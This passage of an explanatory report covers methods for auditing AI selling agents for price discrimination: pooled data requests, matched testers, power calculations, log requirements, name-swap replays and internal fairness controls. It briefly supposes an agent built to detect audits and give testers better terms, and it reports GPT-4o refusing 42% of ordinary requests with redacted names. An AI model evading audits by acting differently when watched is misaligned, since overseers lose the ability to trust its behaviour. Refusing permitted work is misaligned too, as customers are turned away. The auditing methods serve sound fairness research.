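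The volunteers could see prices but not how they were set. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand that information. In October 2026, it ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber and Walmart, to document the inputs and tools they use to set prices or pay, as James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Each company has 45 days to respond.

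### Asking the firm for its data

People in the UK and the EU have a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and can pool what they get. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled data from 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. Replies typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers removed names and scrambled the drivers' identity numbers. They matched payments to trips by time because Uber hadn't included trip numbers.

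Uber used to keep a fixed share of every fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber's average share afterwards was still 25%, so the change could not be seen from the average alone. But the median share was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares.

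Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers from both the year before the change and the year after. The drivers' average pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Ninety-three earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and neither hours worked nor experience clearly explained why their pay then changed differently. The drivers whose hourly pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

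Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The drivers were volunteers, perhaps because they were unhappy with Uber, and made up a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. Fares for the year before dynamic pricing were missing because the meaning of the field that recorded them had changed. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

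Only one driver carries out each trip, so the files can't show what Uber would have paid another driver for it. That is their main weakness for comparing like with like. They do show that pay became more unequal among the drivers in the study, which is a good reason to look further.

Customers of a firm's agent could use the same method. Ben could ask for the transcript of his negotiation and any profile or score the firm had attached to him. Binns and colleagues note that data requests can reveal such scores, which testers never see. If 200 customers pooled their replies, they might find that the agent had marked some of them as willing to pay more. But they would depend on the firm to keep those records and hand them over.

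### Putting testers in front of an agent

Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent selling repair contracts charges women more than men. The auditor creates two customers who own the same model of fridge, live on the same street and use the same kind of phone, but one has a woman's name and the other a man's. In some ways this is easier than sending people to a car dealership, because the testers can type the same words and the agent can't see their clothes or hear their voices.

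Testers following the same script can end up saying different things once the agent quotes them different prices. Suppose both testers open at $70 for the $100 contract, and the agent asks the man for $90 and the woman for $96. If they split the difference, he now offers $80 and she offers $83. Her higher offer may lead to a higher price, and part of the final gap will come from the script. Under the fixed-concession rule, both testers offer $76, which is $70 plus 20% of the $30 gap to the list price. Fixed concessions therefore suit an auditor who wants to hold the customer's side constant, though splitting the difference is probably closer to how people haggle.

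The agent may also ask one tester about the fridge and the other about a budget. Ayres and Siegelman gave their testers a long list of answers to likely questions, and an auditor of an agent would need the same, plus a neutral reply for anything unexpected. The facts that testers volunteer shouldn't depend on how the agent replies. It also makes sense to report both the first quote, which is the cleaner comparison, and the final terms, which are closer to what a customer would get.

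Memory is a bigger problem with AI agents than it was with salespeople. At the car dealerships, the two testers in a pair rarely met the same salesperson, but the firm's agent may serve everyone and keep records. Ayres and Siegelman found that the first tester in a pair faced a price about $200 higher than the second. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an effect that size would have ruined the study if the white man had always gone second. They avoided this problem by randomising the order.

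An auditor of an agent can have both testers talk to it at the same time, as the Instacart volunteers did, so that the agent can't learn from one conversation before the other begins. This also protects against a change of model or discount policy between the two conversations.

The agent might still detect that two customers on one street were typing identical sentences. It could treat them as the same person, or identify the audit and offer both its best price. A firm might deliberately build an agent to evade audits in this way. To make detection harder, the auditor can write several versions of each message and assign them at random, so that no version goes mainly to one sex. New accounts may also reveal testers, and they will get the terms the agent offers to strangers, so an auditor needs real loyal customers to find out how the agent treats them.

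### How many pairs?

Even a fair agent will sometimes quote the woman more than the man by chance. The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on how much the price difference within a pair varies, and on the smallest average gap worth finding. Suppose the standard deviation of that difference is $12 and the auditor wants to detect a gap of $3. The usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 3² ≈ 126 pairs

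The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real gap. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $3.

Asad and colleagues planned for the same ratio, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, and their software gave a slightly higher figure of 128. They raised it to 191 because they were testing five outcomes, and each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who compares price, cancellation rights and late fees should make a similar adjustment.

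The formula applies to complete pairs, meaning those that produce two prices. If only 42% of pairs were complete, as on Facebook Marketplace, the auditor would have to start 300 pairs, or 600 conversations, to finish with 126. A commercial agent should answer more reliably than a person selling shoes on Marketplace, but it may pass some customers to staff or refuse to quote a price.

Halving the price gap an auditor wants to detect, from $3 to $1.50, quadruples the number of tester pairs needed, to about 500. An auditor should therefore begin with a pilot in which the two testers in each pair are identical. The spread of their price differences shows how much the agent's prices vary by chance.

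If the whole $12 standard deviation comes from the agent's own randomness, each tester could get four independent quotes and average them. That would halve the standard deviation to $6 and cut the number of pairs needed to 32. The audit would still take about as many conversations, 256 instead of 252, because each of the 64 testers would need four. Averaging would help if matched testers were hard to recruit, provided that the agent didn't treat the repeated requests as haggling.

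A $3 gap across 126 pairs would be decent evidence that the agent treats women worse on average, but it wouldn't show that any particular woman overpaid because of her sex.

### Using AI as the tester

The car testers' negotiations lasted about 45 minutes on average. At that rate, 252 conversations would take 189 hours, so an auditor might want to use AI testers instead. An AI tester doesn't get bored, can hold both conversations at once, and can easily be run without being told the study's purpose.

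But a language model can behave differently when it plays different people. The buyer's agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment haggled like the students or audiophiles they represented, without being told to. If a model is told it is playing a woman, it may write more politely or concede sooner, and the auditor will then blame the firm's agent for a gap that the tester created.

The remedy is to hide the customer's identity from the model that writes the customer's messages. Separate software can add the name and account details afterwards, and it should remove the name from the agent's replies before passing them to the model. This is a stricter version of what Ayres and Siegelman did when they kept their testers unaware of the study's aim.

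Blinding works less well when the suspected cause is the way someone writes. To compare dialects, for example, the auditor has to change the wording. The auditor would do better to write the messages in advance and have speakers of each dialect check that both versions make the same request and are equally firm.

The firm's agent may also recognise an AI tester as software and bargain harder, or more softly, than it would with a person. Running a few dozen pairs with human testers would help show whether the results apply to people. Extra conversations with AI testers are cheap, so an auditor can run enough of them to make a five-cent gap statistically significant. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

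### When the firm forbids testing

A firm's terms of service can ban false identities, such as the invented profiles in the Facebook study, or automated conversations, which would include those held by AI testers. In a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms isn't by itself a crime under the main American hacking law. The firm could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, which may deter a small research group.

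Firms have some legitimate reasons to ban testing. Fake customers waste staff time, which is why Ayres and Siegelman sent their testers at quiet hours and told them to leave if all the salespeople were busy. This matters less for an agent that can talk to many people at once, but hundreds of testers who haggle and never buy could distort what it learns about real demand. A ban on all testing is still hard to justify when the auditor could limit the number of conversations and tell the firm afterwards which ones to delete from its data.

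Real customers who share their own quotes avoid the problem of false identities, though a firm may also try to stop them from comparing prices. Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. One driver in the Oxford study had asked, and learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. The data requests did not require asking passengers, but Binns and colleagues warn that getting companies to comply often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

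A firm that wants to allow honest testing can't ask auditors to register with it, because its agent might then treat them better than everyone else. A regulator could instead keep the list of test accounts and give it to the firm only after the test.

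## Auditing from inside with records, replays and statistics

An auditor whom the firm lets in can work from its records instead of posing as a customer. The records can show every customer's terms, what each contract cost to honour, the discount limits in the agent's instructions, and the conversations that ended without a sale. The auditor can also run the agent again on Ben's case. Outsiders often lack the most important fact. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) looked for signs of discrimination in data on Chicago mortgage applications. The data didn't include credit scores, so the study couldn't fully separate discrimination from legitimate caution about risk.

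### What the firm has to log

None of this works unless the firm kept the right records.

| What to log | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received about the customer and the deal | Match Ben with similar customers, or rerun his case |
| The exact version and settings of the model | Rerun the agent Ben dealt with, and not its successor |
| The instructions and discount limits in force that day | Tell whether the firm or the model caused a gap |
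| Every offer, with both sides' messages | Find the turn at which two deals diverged |
| The reason the agent gave for each offer | Check whether changing that fact changes the offer |
| The final terms, including fees and rights, and every failed negotiation | Compare whole deals, and count the people who left without one |

Some of this is easy to lose. The software behind *AgentFairBench*, the test of bias in agents' decisions, saved each decision and score but none of the models' reasoning. For some runs in August 2026 it recorded only the tier of model that answered, such as "Sonnet", and not the exact version. Nobody can now recover the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The developers can recalculate every published figure from the saved decisions, but they can't reproduce most of those decisions.

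Exact settings wouldn't fully solve this. When the developers sent the same request three times to a model running on their own machine at temperature zero, they got two different actions. A firm can't count on generating the original offers again, so it has to keep them.

An auditor can test the reasons an agent logs. Suppose the agent logged that it quoted Ben $98 because he lives two hours from the nearest technician. The auditor can rerun the case with a ten-minute journey. If the agent still quotes about $98 over several runs, distance wasn't the reason.

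A firm might also alter its log before an audit. To make this detectable, it could send a regulator a hash of the log every night. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. *AgentFairBench* published a hash of its secret test cases so that it could later prove they hadn't been swapped. A firm's nightly hash would expose edits made after it was sent, but not entries that were false from the start.

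### The nearest comparable customers

Situation testing starts from one complaint and searches the records for the people most similar to the complainant. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give the example of a bank that decides on loans from salary and account balance. It rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The auditor finds equal numbers of women and men whose figures are closest to hers, and compares how often the bank rejected each group. Including several people in each group helps show whether her rejection was part of a pattern or a fluke.

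For repair contracts, the auditor would match customers on permitted grounds, such as the age of the appliance, the technician's travel time and the cover they chose, within a period when costs and instructions stayed the same. Suppose Ben suspects that the agent charges men more. The ten men most like him paid $96 on average and the ten women most like him paid $86, with a standard deviation of $8 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the $10 gap runs from about $2.50 to $17.50. That is a good reason to read the transcripts, but Ben can't infer from it how much he overpaid. Including more customers would narrow the interval, but the added customers would be less like Ben.

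The method also produces false alarms if the auditor applies it to everyone. With 200,000 customers and a 5% threshold, it would produce roughly 10,000 flags even if the agent were perfectly fair. The flags are best used as a list of cases to look at.

A deeper objection is that matching on salary ignores that the woman might have earned more as a man. To try to correct for this, Alvarez and Ruggieri use a causal model of how sex affects salary and savings to construct her male counterpart, who in the example earns 50,796 and has a balance of 13,852. The auditor then compares women like her with men like him. In their experiments, this method found more cases than ordinary situation testing.

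That isn't surprising, since it compares her with richer men. A bank could fairly reply that she can't repay a loan from a salary she doesn't have. The result also depends on the causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri describe as an agreed view of the problem, with no ground truth to check it against. I would use their version to find out how much earlier unfairness carries over into the prices, and the ordinary version to judge whether the agent treated similar records alike.

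Auditors should also check combinations of traits. Suppose an agent charges Black women and white men $96, and white women and Black men $88, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women both pay $92 on average, and so do Black and white customers, so separate checks for sex and race find no difference. Alvarez and Ruggieri confirmed in experiments that testing each trait separately can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination.

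### Mortgage rates and discount points

Regression uses all the records at once to estimate the average gap between groups after adjusting for other recorded facts. The best-known recent example in lending, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), examines American mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures or the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turn into securities. Lenders bear little of the default risk on such loans, so they have little reason to charge riskier borrowers more.

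Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that this cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. Online "fintech" lenders had gaps similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller ones on some FHA loans, so moving the decision from a loan officer to software evidently didn't remove the gap.

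In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) objected that Bartlett and colleagues, in an earlier version of this work, hadn't directly observed the "discount points" borrowers paid. American borrowers can pay these points upfront, each worth 1% of the loan, to get a lower interest rate. They can also accept a higher rate and receive cash towards their closing costs. Someone with a higher rate may therefore have paid less at the start.

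Bhutta and Hizmo had rates, points and other key details for FHA loans from 2014 and 2015. Before adjustment, Black borrowers' rates were about 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than white borrowers', and Hispanic borrowers' were about 10 higher. Adjusting for credit score, place, week and lender cut the gaps to 2 or 3 basis points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid fewer points, which offset the remaining gaps. At any given interest rate, lenders offered all groups virtually the same points.

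This is a strong reply, but it doesn't fully clear the lenders. They earned about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers than from white ones, because they kept part of the extra value of higher-rate loans. Bhutta and Hizmo think minority borrowers chose such loans more often because they had less cash to spare, but they couldn't rule out that lenders had steered these borrowers toward them.

Even with both columns, an auditor can easily compare the wrong thing. According to *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, minority borrowers can appear to pay the same closing costs as white borrowers with the same rate, yet a higher rate than white borrowers with the same closing costs. The paper therefore compares the menus of rates and points that lenders offered each group, and tests whether one group would have preferred the other's. This is close to the envy test for whole bargains. In data from 2018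 and 2019, Black borrowers would on average have accepted a rate at least 2.0 basis points higher in exchange for white borrowers' menus, and Hispanic borrowers a rate 1.5 basis points higher. On a $160,000 loan, 2 basis points is $32 a year. The gaps were concentrated among the more creditworthy borrowers.

So the dispute is now over small amounts per borrower, at least for recent loans of this kind. Gaps were once much larger. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities, 2000-2023* compares neighbourhoods instead of individual borrowers. It reports an adjusted gap of 19 basis points between majority Black and Hispanic areas and majority white ones for home purchases in 2004, the peak year, and a sharp fall in 2023.

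A haggling agent creates the same difficulty whenever it trades price against other terms. If women accept a higher price in return for free cancellation more often than men do, a regression on price alone will show a gap between them that the cancellation rights may explain. The auditor needs to know whether the agent offered men the same trade.

### Profit as a test

A regression that adjusts for everything can be as misleading as one that leaves something out. Suppose pricing software uses a thousand facts about each customer but not their sex. A regression that adjusts for all thousand will correctly find that sex has no effect of its own on price, even if the software consistently overestimates the cost of serving women.

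In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) got around this by comparing profits. An American online lender gave them data on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, including all the facts its software used to estimate risk. If a lender judges risk correctly and prices accordingly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If loans to women earn more, women are paying too much for the risk they pose.

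| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, the lender had overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers, relative to their risk. The result for Black borrowers is the opposite of the one for mortgages. Robert Bartlett worked on both studies, but they covered different kinds of loans and used different tests.

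Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for why loans to men and Black borrowers earned less. The first was risk, but the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned more. The researchers also tested whether these borrowers were better at turning down bad offers. The gaps remained when they estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the loan they first asked for.

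The most likely cause was inaccurate risk estimates. The lender withheld its actual risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same facts. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but American lending law forbids using them. The researchers estimated that the correction would also have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points.

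For repair contracts, the firm would subtract what each contract cost to honour from what the customer paid. If it made $30 on the average woman and $22 on the average man, women paid $8 more relative to their cost. The firm would find this gap whether the agent had misjudged women's costs or noticed that they would pay more. But it must wait a year to learn the costs, and it has no profits to compare for customers the agent turned away. As Coots and colleagues point out, a lender could reject minority applicants at random and still pass the test.

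### Replaying a decision under another name

Replaying a case with one fact changed shows what the agent would have done with the same person, so it tests cause more directly than comparing records of what happened to different people.

*AgentFairBench* applies it to hiring, lending and medical triage. The developers wrote profiles that said nothing about race or sex, then made six copies of each, giving each copy a name that Americans associate with white, Black or Hispanic men or women. For job candidates, the model decided whether to advance them and scored them from 0 to 100. For loans, it approved or refused the application and picked one of five interest-rate tiers. For patients, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5. The developers tried up to five versions of the prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that had the model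 act out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

Running such a test with 1,080 decisions on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost only about $2.20. The hard part is distinguishing a real effect of names from variation the agent would show anyway.

### Six names against two runs

An early draft of *AgentFairBench* reported signs of substantial bias that were almost entirely illusory. It used the obvious test of comparing the spread of answers across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large.

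The reason is that six draws have more chances than two to include an unusually high or low one. Pick any price x. The spread from the lowest quote to the highest will include x unless all the quotes fall above it or all fall below it. If F(x) is the chance that a single quote is at or below x, the chance that the spread of k quotes includes x is 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding this up over every possible price gives the expected spread, or range:

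E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

Suppose an agent's quotes for the same repair contract follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5. Two runs will differ by $5.64 on average, or 1.128 standard deviations. Across six runs under six names, the highest and lowest quotes will differ by $12.67 on average, or 2.534 standard deviations, even if the agent ignores names completely. That is about 2.25 times the average gap between two runs.

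Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent waives a late fee at random 10% of the time, two runs will disagree in 18% of cases, and six runs will include at least one disagreement in 47%.

The remedy is to compare the range of the six answers with the range that noise alone would produce in six answers. To find this corrected noise floor, the auditor reruns each case several times with nothing changed, measures how much the answers vary, and calculates the range expected from six answers that vary that much. Each case needs its own floor because agents' answers vary more on some cases than on others. The developers at first pooled the noise from all their cases, which made the floor too high and could have hidden real bias.

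They then had 34 combinations of model, task and prompt to assess. In 11 of them, all on Llama, the answers hardly varied between runs, so the floor was too close to zero to be useful. In the other 23, the median spread across names was 0.88 times the corrected floor. The spread was clearly above the corrected floor in only two, both on Llama.

### Shuffling the labels

Random variation in an agent's quotes can mask a small but consistent bias. Suppose an agent adds $1 to every quote for one of the six names, and its quotes already vary randomly with a standard deviation of $5. The extra $1 will barely change the range of quotes in any one case. But over 500 cases, the random variation in each name's average shrinks to about 22 cents, which is small enough to detect a $1 difference.

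An auditor can check for this kind of pattern with a randomisation test. If names make no difference, the six answers to a case could just as well have been matched to the names in any other order. The auditor shuffles the name labels within each case, recalculates the average for each group, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. *AgentFairBench* repeats this 10,000 times for each combination. If only 1% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve.

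The auditor has to shuffle labels within each case, because some candidates are stronger than others. Measuring the range within each case doesn't help, because shuffling labels never changes the highest and lowest answers.

Four of the 34 combinations remained significant after the developers corrected for running so many tests. All four were in hiring, two on Claude Sonnet and one each on Claude Fable and Llama. In each, white-male-coded names scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The two Llama combinations with wide spreads were not significant after the correction, so their answers were scattered but favoured no group consistently.

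These effects are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. In one of the Sonnet combinations, the model advanced 50% of candidates with white-male-coded names and 65% of those with Black-female-coded names. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 24 hiring profiles and five names per group, so a few odd names could look like a group effect. The test also shows only that the groups differ, not which group differs from the rest.

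In lending and triage, no combination passed. With 12 profiles and three runs of each, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations but a 48% chance of detecting one of 0.5. If the noise in an agent's quotes has a standard deviation of $5, the test would probably detect a $4 surcharge but miss a $2.50 one about half the time. The developers recommend 36 profiles with three runs each.

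### Replaying a whole negotiation

Every decision in *AgentFairBench* takes a single call to the model. A negotiation is harder to replay because the customer's later messages depend on the agent's earlier ones. Suppose the auditor reruns Ben's case under a woman's name, and the agent opens at $92 instead of $98. Ben's logged reply, "$98 is too much", no longer makes sense.

One solution is to keep the transcript fixed up to a certain turn and replay only the agent's next reply. This tests each reply separately, but it leaves the effects of earlier replies in place. If the agent's second message discouraged Ben from haggling, he will already be discouraged in every replay of a later turn. This method also can't show how small differences add up over a conversation.

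The auditor could instead have software play the customer, using either a fixed bargaining rule or a language model that can't see the customer's name, as in an audit from outside.

Noise also builds up across replies. If each of six replies independently shifts the final price with a standard deviation of $3, the total standard deviation is about $7.35. The number of runs an auditor needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting the same gap would take six times as many runs as with a single reply.

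A long conversation also contains more clues about who the customer is. Swapping Ben's name for a woman's does little to hide that he is a man if he has mentioned that he is a retired priest. If the agent has a memory or looks up rivals' prices, the auditor also needs a copy of that memory or those prices as they stood on the day of the conversation.

I would combine single-turn replays with full simulated negotiations. Replays of the opening offer and of the response to the first request for a discount take little enough computation to run on thousands of logged cases, and terms often diverge at these two points. The full simulations can then show whether the gaps grow or close by the end.

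Auditors can also use replay to check whether a price rests on permitted grounds. If Ben's quotes drop when the auditor deletes his remark about the insulin but keeps the one about the strange noise, the agent was charging him more because of his need.

### When nobody recorded the customer's race

An auditor can run a replay without knowing anyone's real race or sex, because the auditor makes up the names. Comparing people within a firm's records requires that information, which firms often don't have. American lenders, for example, aren't allowed to collect it from applicants for loans other than mortgages.

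Coots and colleagues therefore used the lender's estimates. The lender had inferred sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose, to keep it simple, that 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the customer's neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black people in the country and one in every 10,000 white people. The odds that the customer is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%.

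Errors in such guesses usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose one group pays $90 and an equally large group pays $100, and the auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. The people the auditor counts as the first group will pay $92 on average and the others $98, so a $10 gap looks like $6. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that inferred race may substantially understate racial gaps, so the true gaps may be larger than the ones they found.

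The error can also go the other way, so that the auditor overstates the racial gap. If an agent charges more in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the auditor infers race partly from neighbourhood, the people labelled Black will be mostly those who live in these areas and pay the higher price. Black customers who live elsewhere and pay the lower price will often be counted as white.

Asking customers would be more accurate. An independent auditor could ask them after the sale and keep the answers from the firm's agent, though people who feel badly treated might be more willing to reply.

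### Buyers whom nobody can identify

Buyers' agents could make the missing data problem much worse. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. A seller who can't tell whom the agent represents has no address, purchase history or inferred race to base a price on. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that this seller can't discriminate, even by proxy.

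But the same anonymity also removes the proof of unequal treatment. A claimant usually needs to point to a comparable customer who was treated differently, but the seller's records show only other anonymous agents. A statistical claim requires knowing which customers belong to which group. American courts also expect claimants to present plausible facts before they have any right to see the seller's files. Mukherjee and Chang describe this as a closed loop, in which people can't bring a claim without facts that they could discover only by bringing one.

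Anonymity doesn't always prevent discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge in a footnote that a device's fingerprint, payment data, a delivery address or links between sessions could identify the buyer, but they don't mention what an agent reveals as it shops. Alavi and Nozari found that an agent's questions and reactions to prices can reveal roughly what its customer would pay. They didn't test for race or sex, but some requests reveal protected characteristics too. For example, asking whether headphones work with a hearing aid suggests that the customer has hearing loss.

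Anonymity could therefore leave the seller able to personalise the price and nobody able to show whom it harmed. Some deals also can't be anonymous. For example, Ben can't hide his address from a firm that has to send someone to his fridge.

Anonymity may also spread unevenly. Mukherjee and Chang expect richer and more technically skilled people to adopt such agents first, which would concentrate discrimination on everyone else. An auditor who used only identifiable customers' records would then study a poorer and less typical group. Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents.

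Auditors can still get some evidence of unequal treatment when buyers are anonymous. Replays and paired tests use invented customers, whose details the auditor already knows. Ben can also keep his own agent's transcript. The company that provides the buyers' agents may know who its users are and what each paid. With 50,000 users, it could compare the terms that one seller gave to men and women without telling the seller anyone's name.

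Mukherjee and Chang suggest that providers might keep audit trails and release them only when a judge approves, but they acknowledge that many claimants would never reach a judge. Providers could instead publish the average terms each large seller gives each group, which would give claimants a starting point. This would require users to trust the provider with information about their race or sex. The provider's own agents might also cause a gap in the averages by bargaining less hard for some users, so someone other than the provider should check the figures.

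## Building an agent that keeps its terms consistent

An audit usually finds a price gap after some customers have already paid more. To prevent the gap, a firm can start by telling its agent to treat comparable customers alike. This takes almost no effort, but there is now a fair amount of evidence that it doesn't work reliably.

### Telling the model to be fair

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race or sex. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple version of the task, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer's prompt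 might contain, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12%. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2% to 11%. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini read Meta's description of its culture and answered only yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9%. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering. It came back when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

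Two studies from 2026 also found that changing the prompt didn't reliably reduce gender bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, which wasn't a significant improvement. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking a model to explain its reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced bias.

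Rewording the rest of the prompt isn't a reliable fix either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert gave non-white candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same size.

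All of this evidence comes from hiring, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to prices. But a selling agent's prompt is at least as crowded, with product details, discount limits and a brand voice. A firm that relies on a fairness instruction should test it inside the full prompt and retest it whenever the prompt changes.

### Changing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal workings. As a model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black people and text about white people, and used the difference to find the direction that represents race in each layer. Then, while the model assessed a real résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

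v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the race direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every candidate's activation has the same value, b, along the race direction. The researchers did the same for sex.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

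The main obstacle is that a firm can't make this edit to a closed model it rents over the internet. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models in their study. The edit also targets only race and sex, so an agent could still charge Ben more afterwards because he sounded keen.

### Six controls outside the model

A firm can put other controls into ordinary software or its own procedures, where they don't depend on the model following instructions. Suppose Ana and Ben want identical contracts and cost the same to serve, but the agent quotes Ben $13 more because his messages sounded more eager.

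| Control | Example | Would it have caught the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | The agent receives the appliance's age, the travel time and the cover, but no income or purchase history | No, because the agent picked up Ben's keenness from the chat |
| Price corridor | Every price must be between $80 and $100 | No, because both prices are inside it |
| Stated conditions | $10 off for a rival's written quote and $5 off for paying upfront | Yes, because Ben could get $85 in the same way as Ana |
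| Recorded reasons | The agent must log a reason for every departure from the list price | Only if the reason is true and someone checks it |
| Comparison with recent deals | No quote may be more than $5 above what comparable customers typically paid | Yes, if most of them paid about $85 |
| Complaints | A member of staff can review the price and refund the difference | Only if Ben learns that others paid less |

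To set the list of permitted inputs, Spivack recommends sorting data into kinds that are always, sometimes or never allowed to affect a price, and filtering out forbidden data before they reach the pricing system. As a result, the firm loses some ability to predict costs and demand.

In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, deleting names worked much better than instructions and removed nearly all of the gap. This was expected because the male and female versions were identical except for the names. Real customers would still differ in how they write, so deleting their names might remove less of the gap. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. A selling agent that did this would turn customers away because of the firm's own privacy filter.

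In a stricter version, one model talks to the customer and fills in a short form with the appliance's age, the cover and any rival quote, and a separate program calculates the price from the form alone. Ben's keenness can then affect the price only if it affects how the model fills in the form. This agent is less flexible, and couldn't have rewarded the shopper who mentioned her four bar stools unless the form had a box for existing customers.

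### Corridors and conditions

A price corridor is easy to enforce because software can block any quote outside it, no matter how persuasive the customer is. To prevent smaller price gaps, the firm has to narrow the corridor. Lowering the ceiling from $100 to $90 means Ben pays at most $90, but raising the floor from $80 to $90 instead would leave Ana, who would pay at most $88, without a contract.

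A lower ceiling can reduce the firm's profit. In the simulated market that Ahmed and colleagues built, merchants could never bid below cost but had no such ceiling. Across the models, profit correlated at 0.99 with the margin on each sale and at 0.88 with the share of sales won. A firm will therefore be tempted to leave the corridor wide, or to set a separate one for each group of customers, which would bring back the gaps. The corridor also has to cover the whole deal, or the agent could keep to the price limit and add a fee.

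Tying concessions to stated conditions addresses the gap more directly, as long as the agent asks every customer about every condition. The discounts will usually have to shrink. If 30% of customers used to get $10 off by asking, the firm spent an average of $3 per customer. If 80% qualify once everyone knows the conditions, the firm can give each of them only $3.75 for the same money. Customers who used to get $10 off by asking lose, while everyone else who qualifies gains.

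Conditions can still exclude people. A discount for paying upfront is harder to get without savings, and a customer with poor English may not understand what counts as a rival's quote. The agent might also encourage Ana to mention a rival's quote but discourage Ben, so the firm should make it ask every customer these questions in the same words.

### Reasons that come before the price

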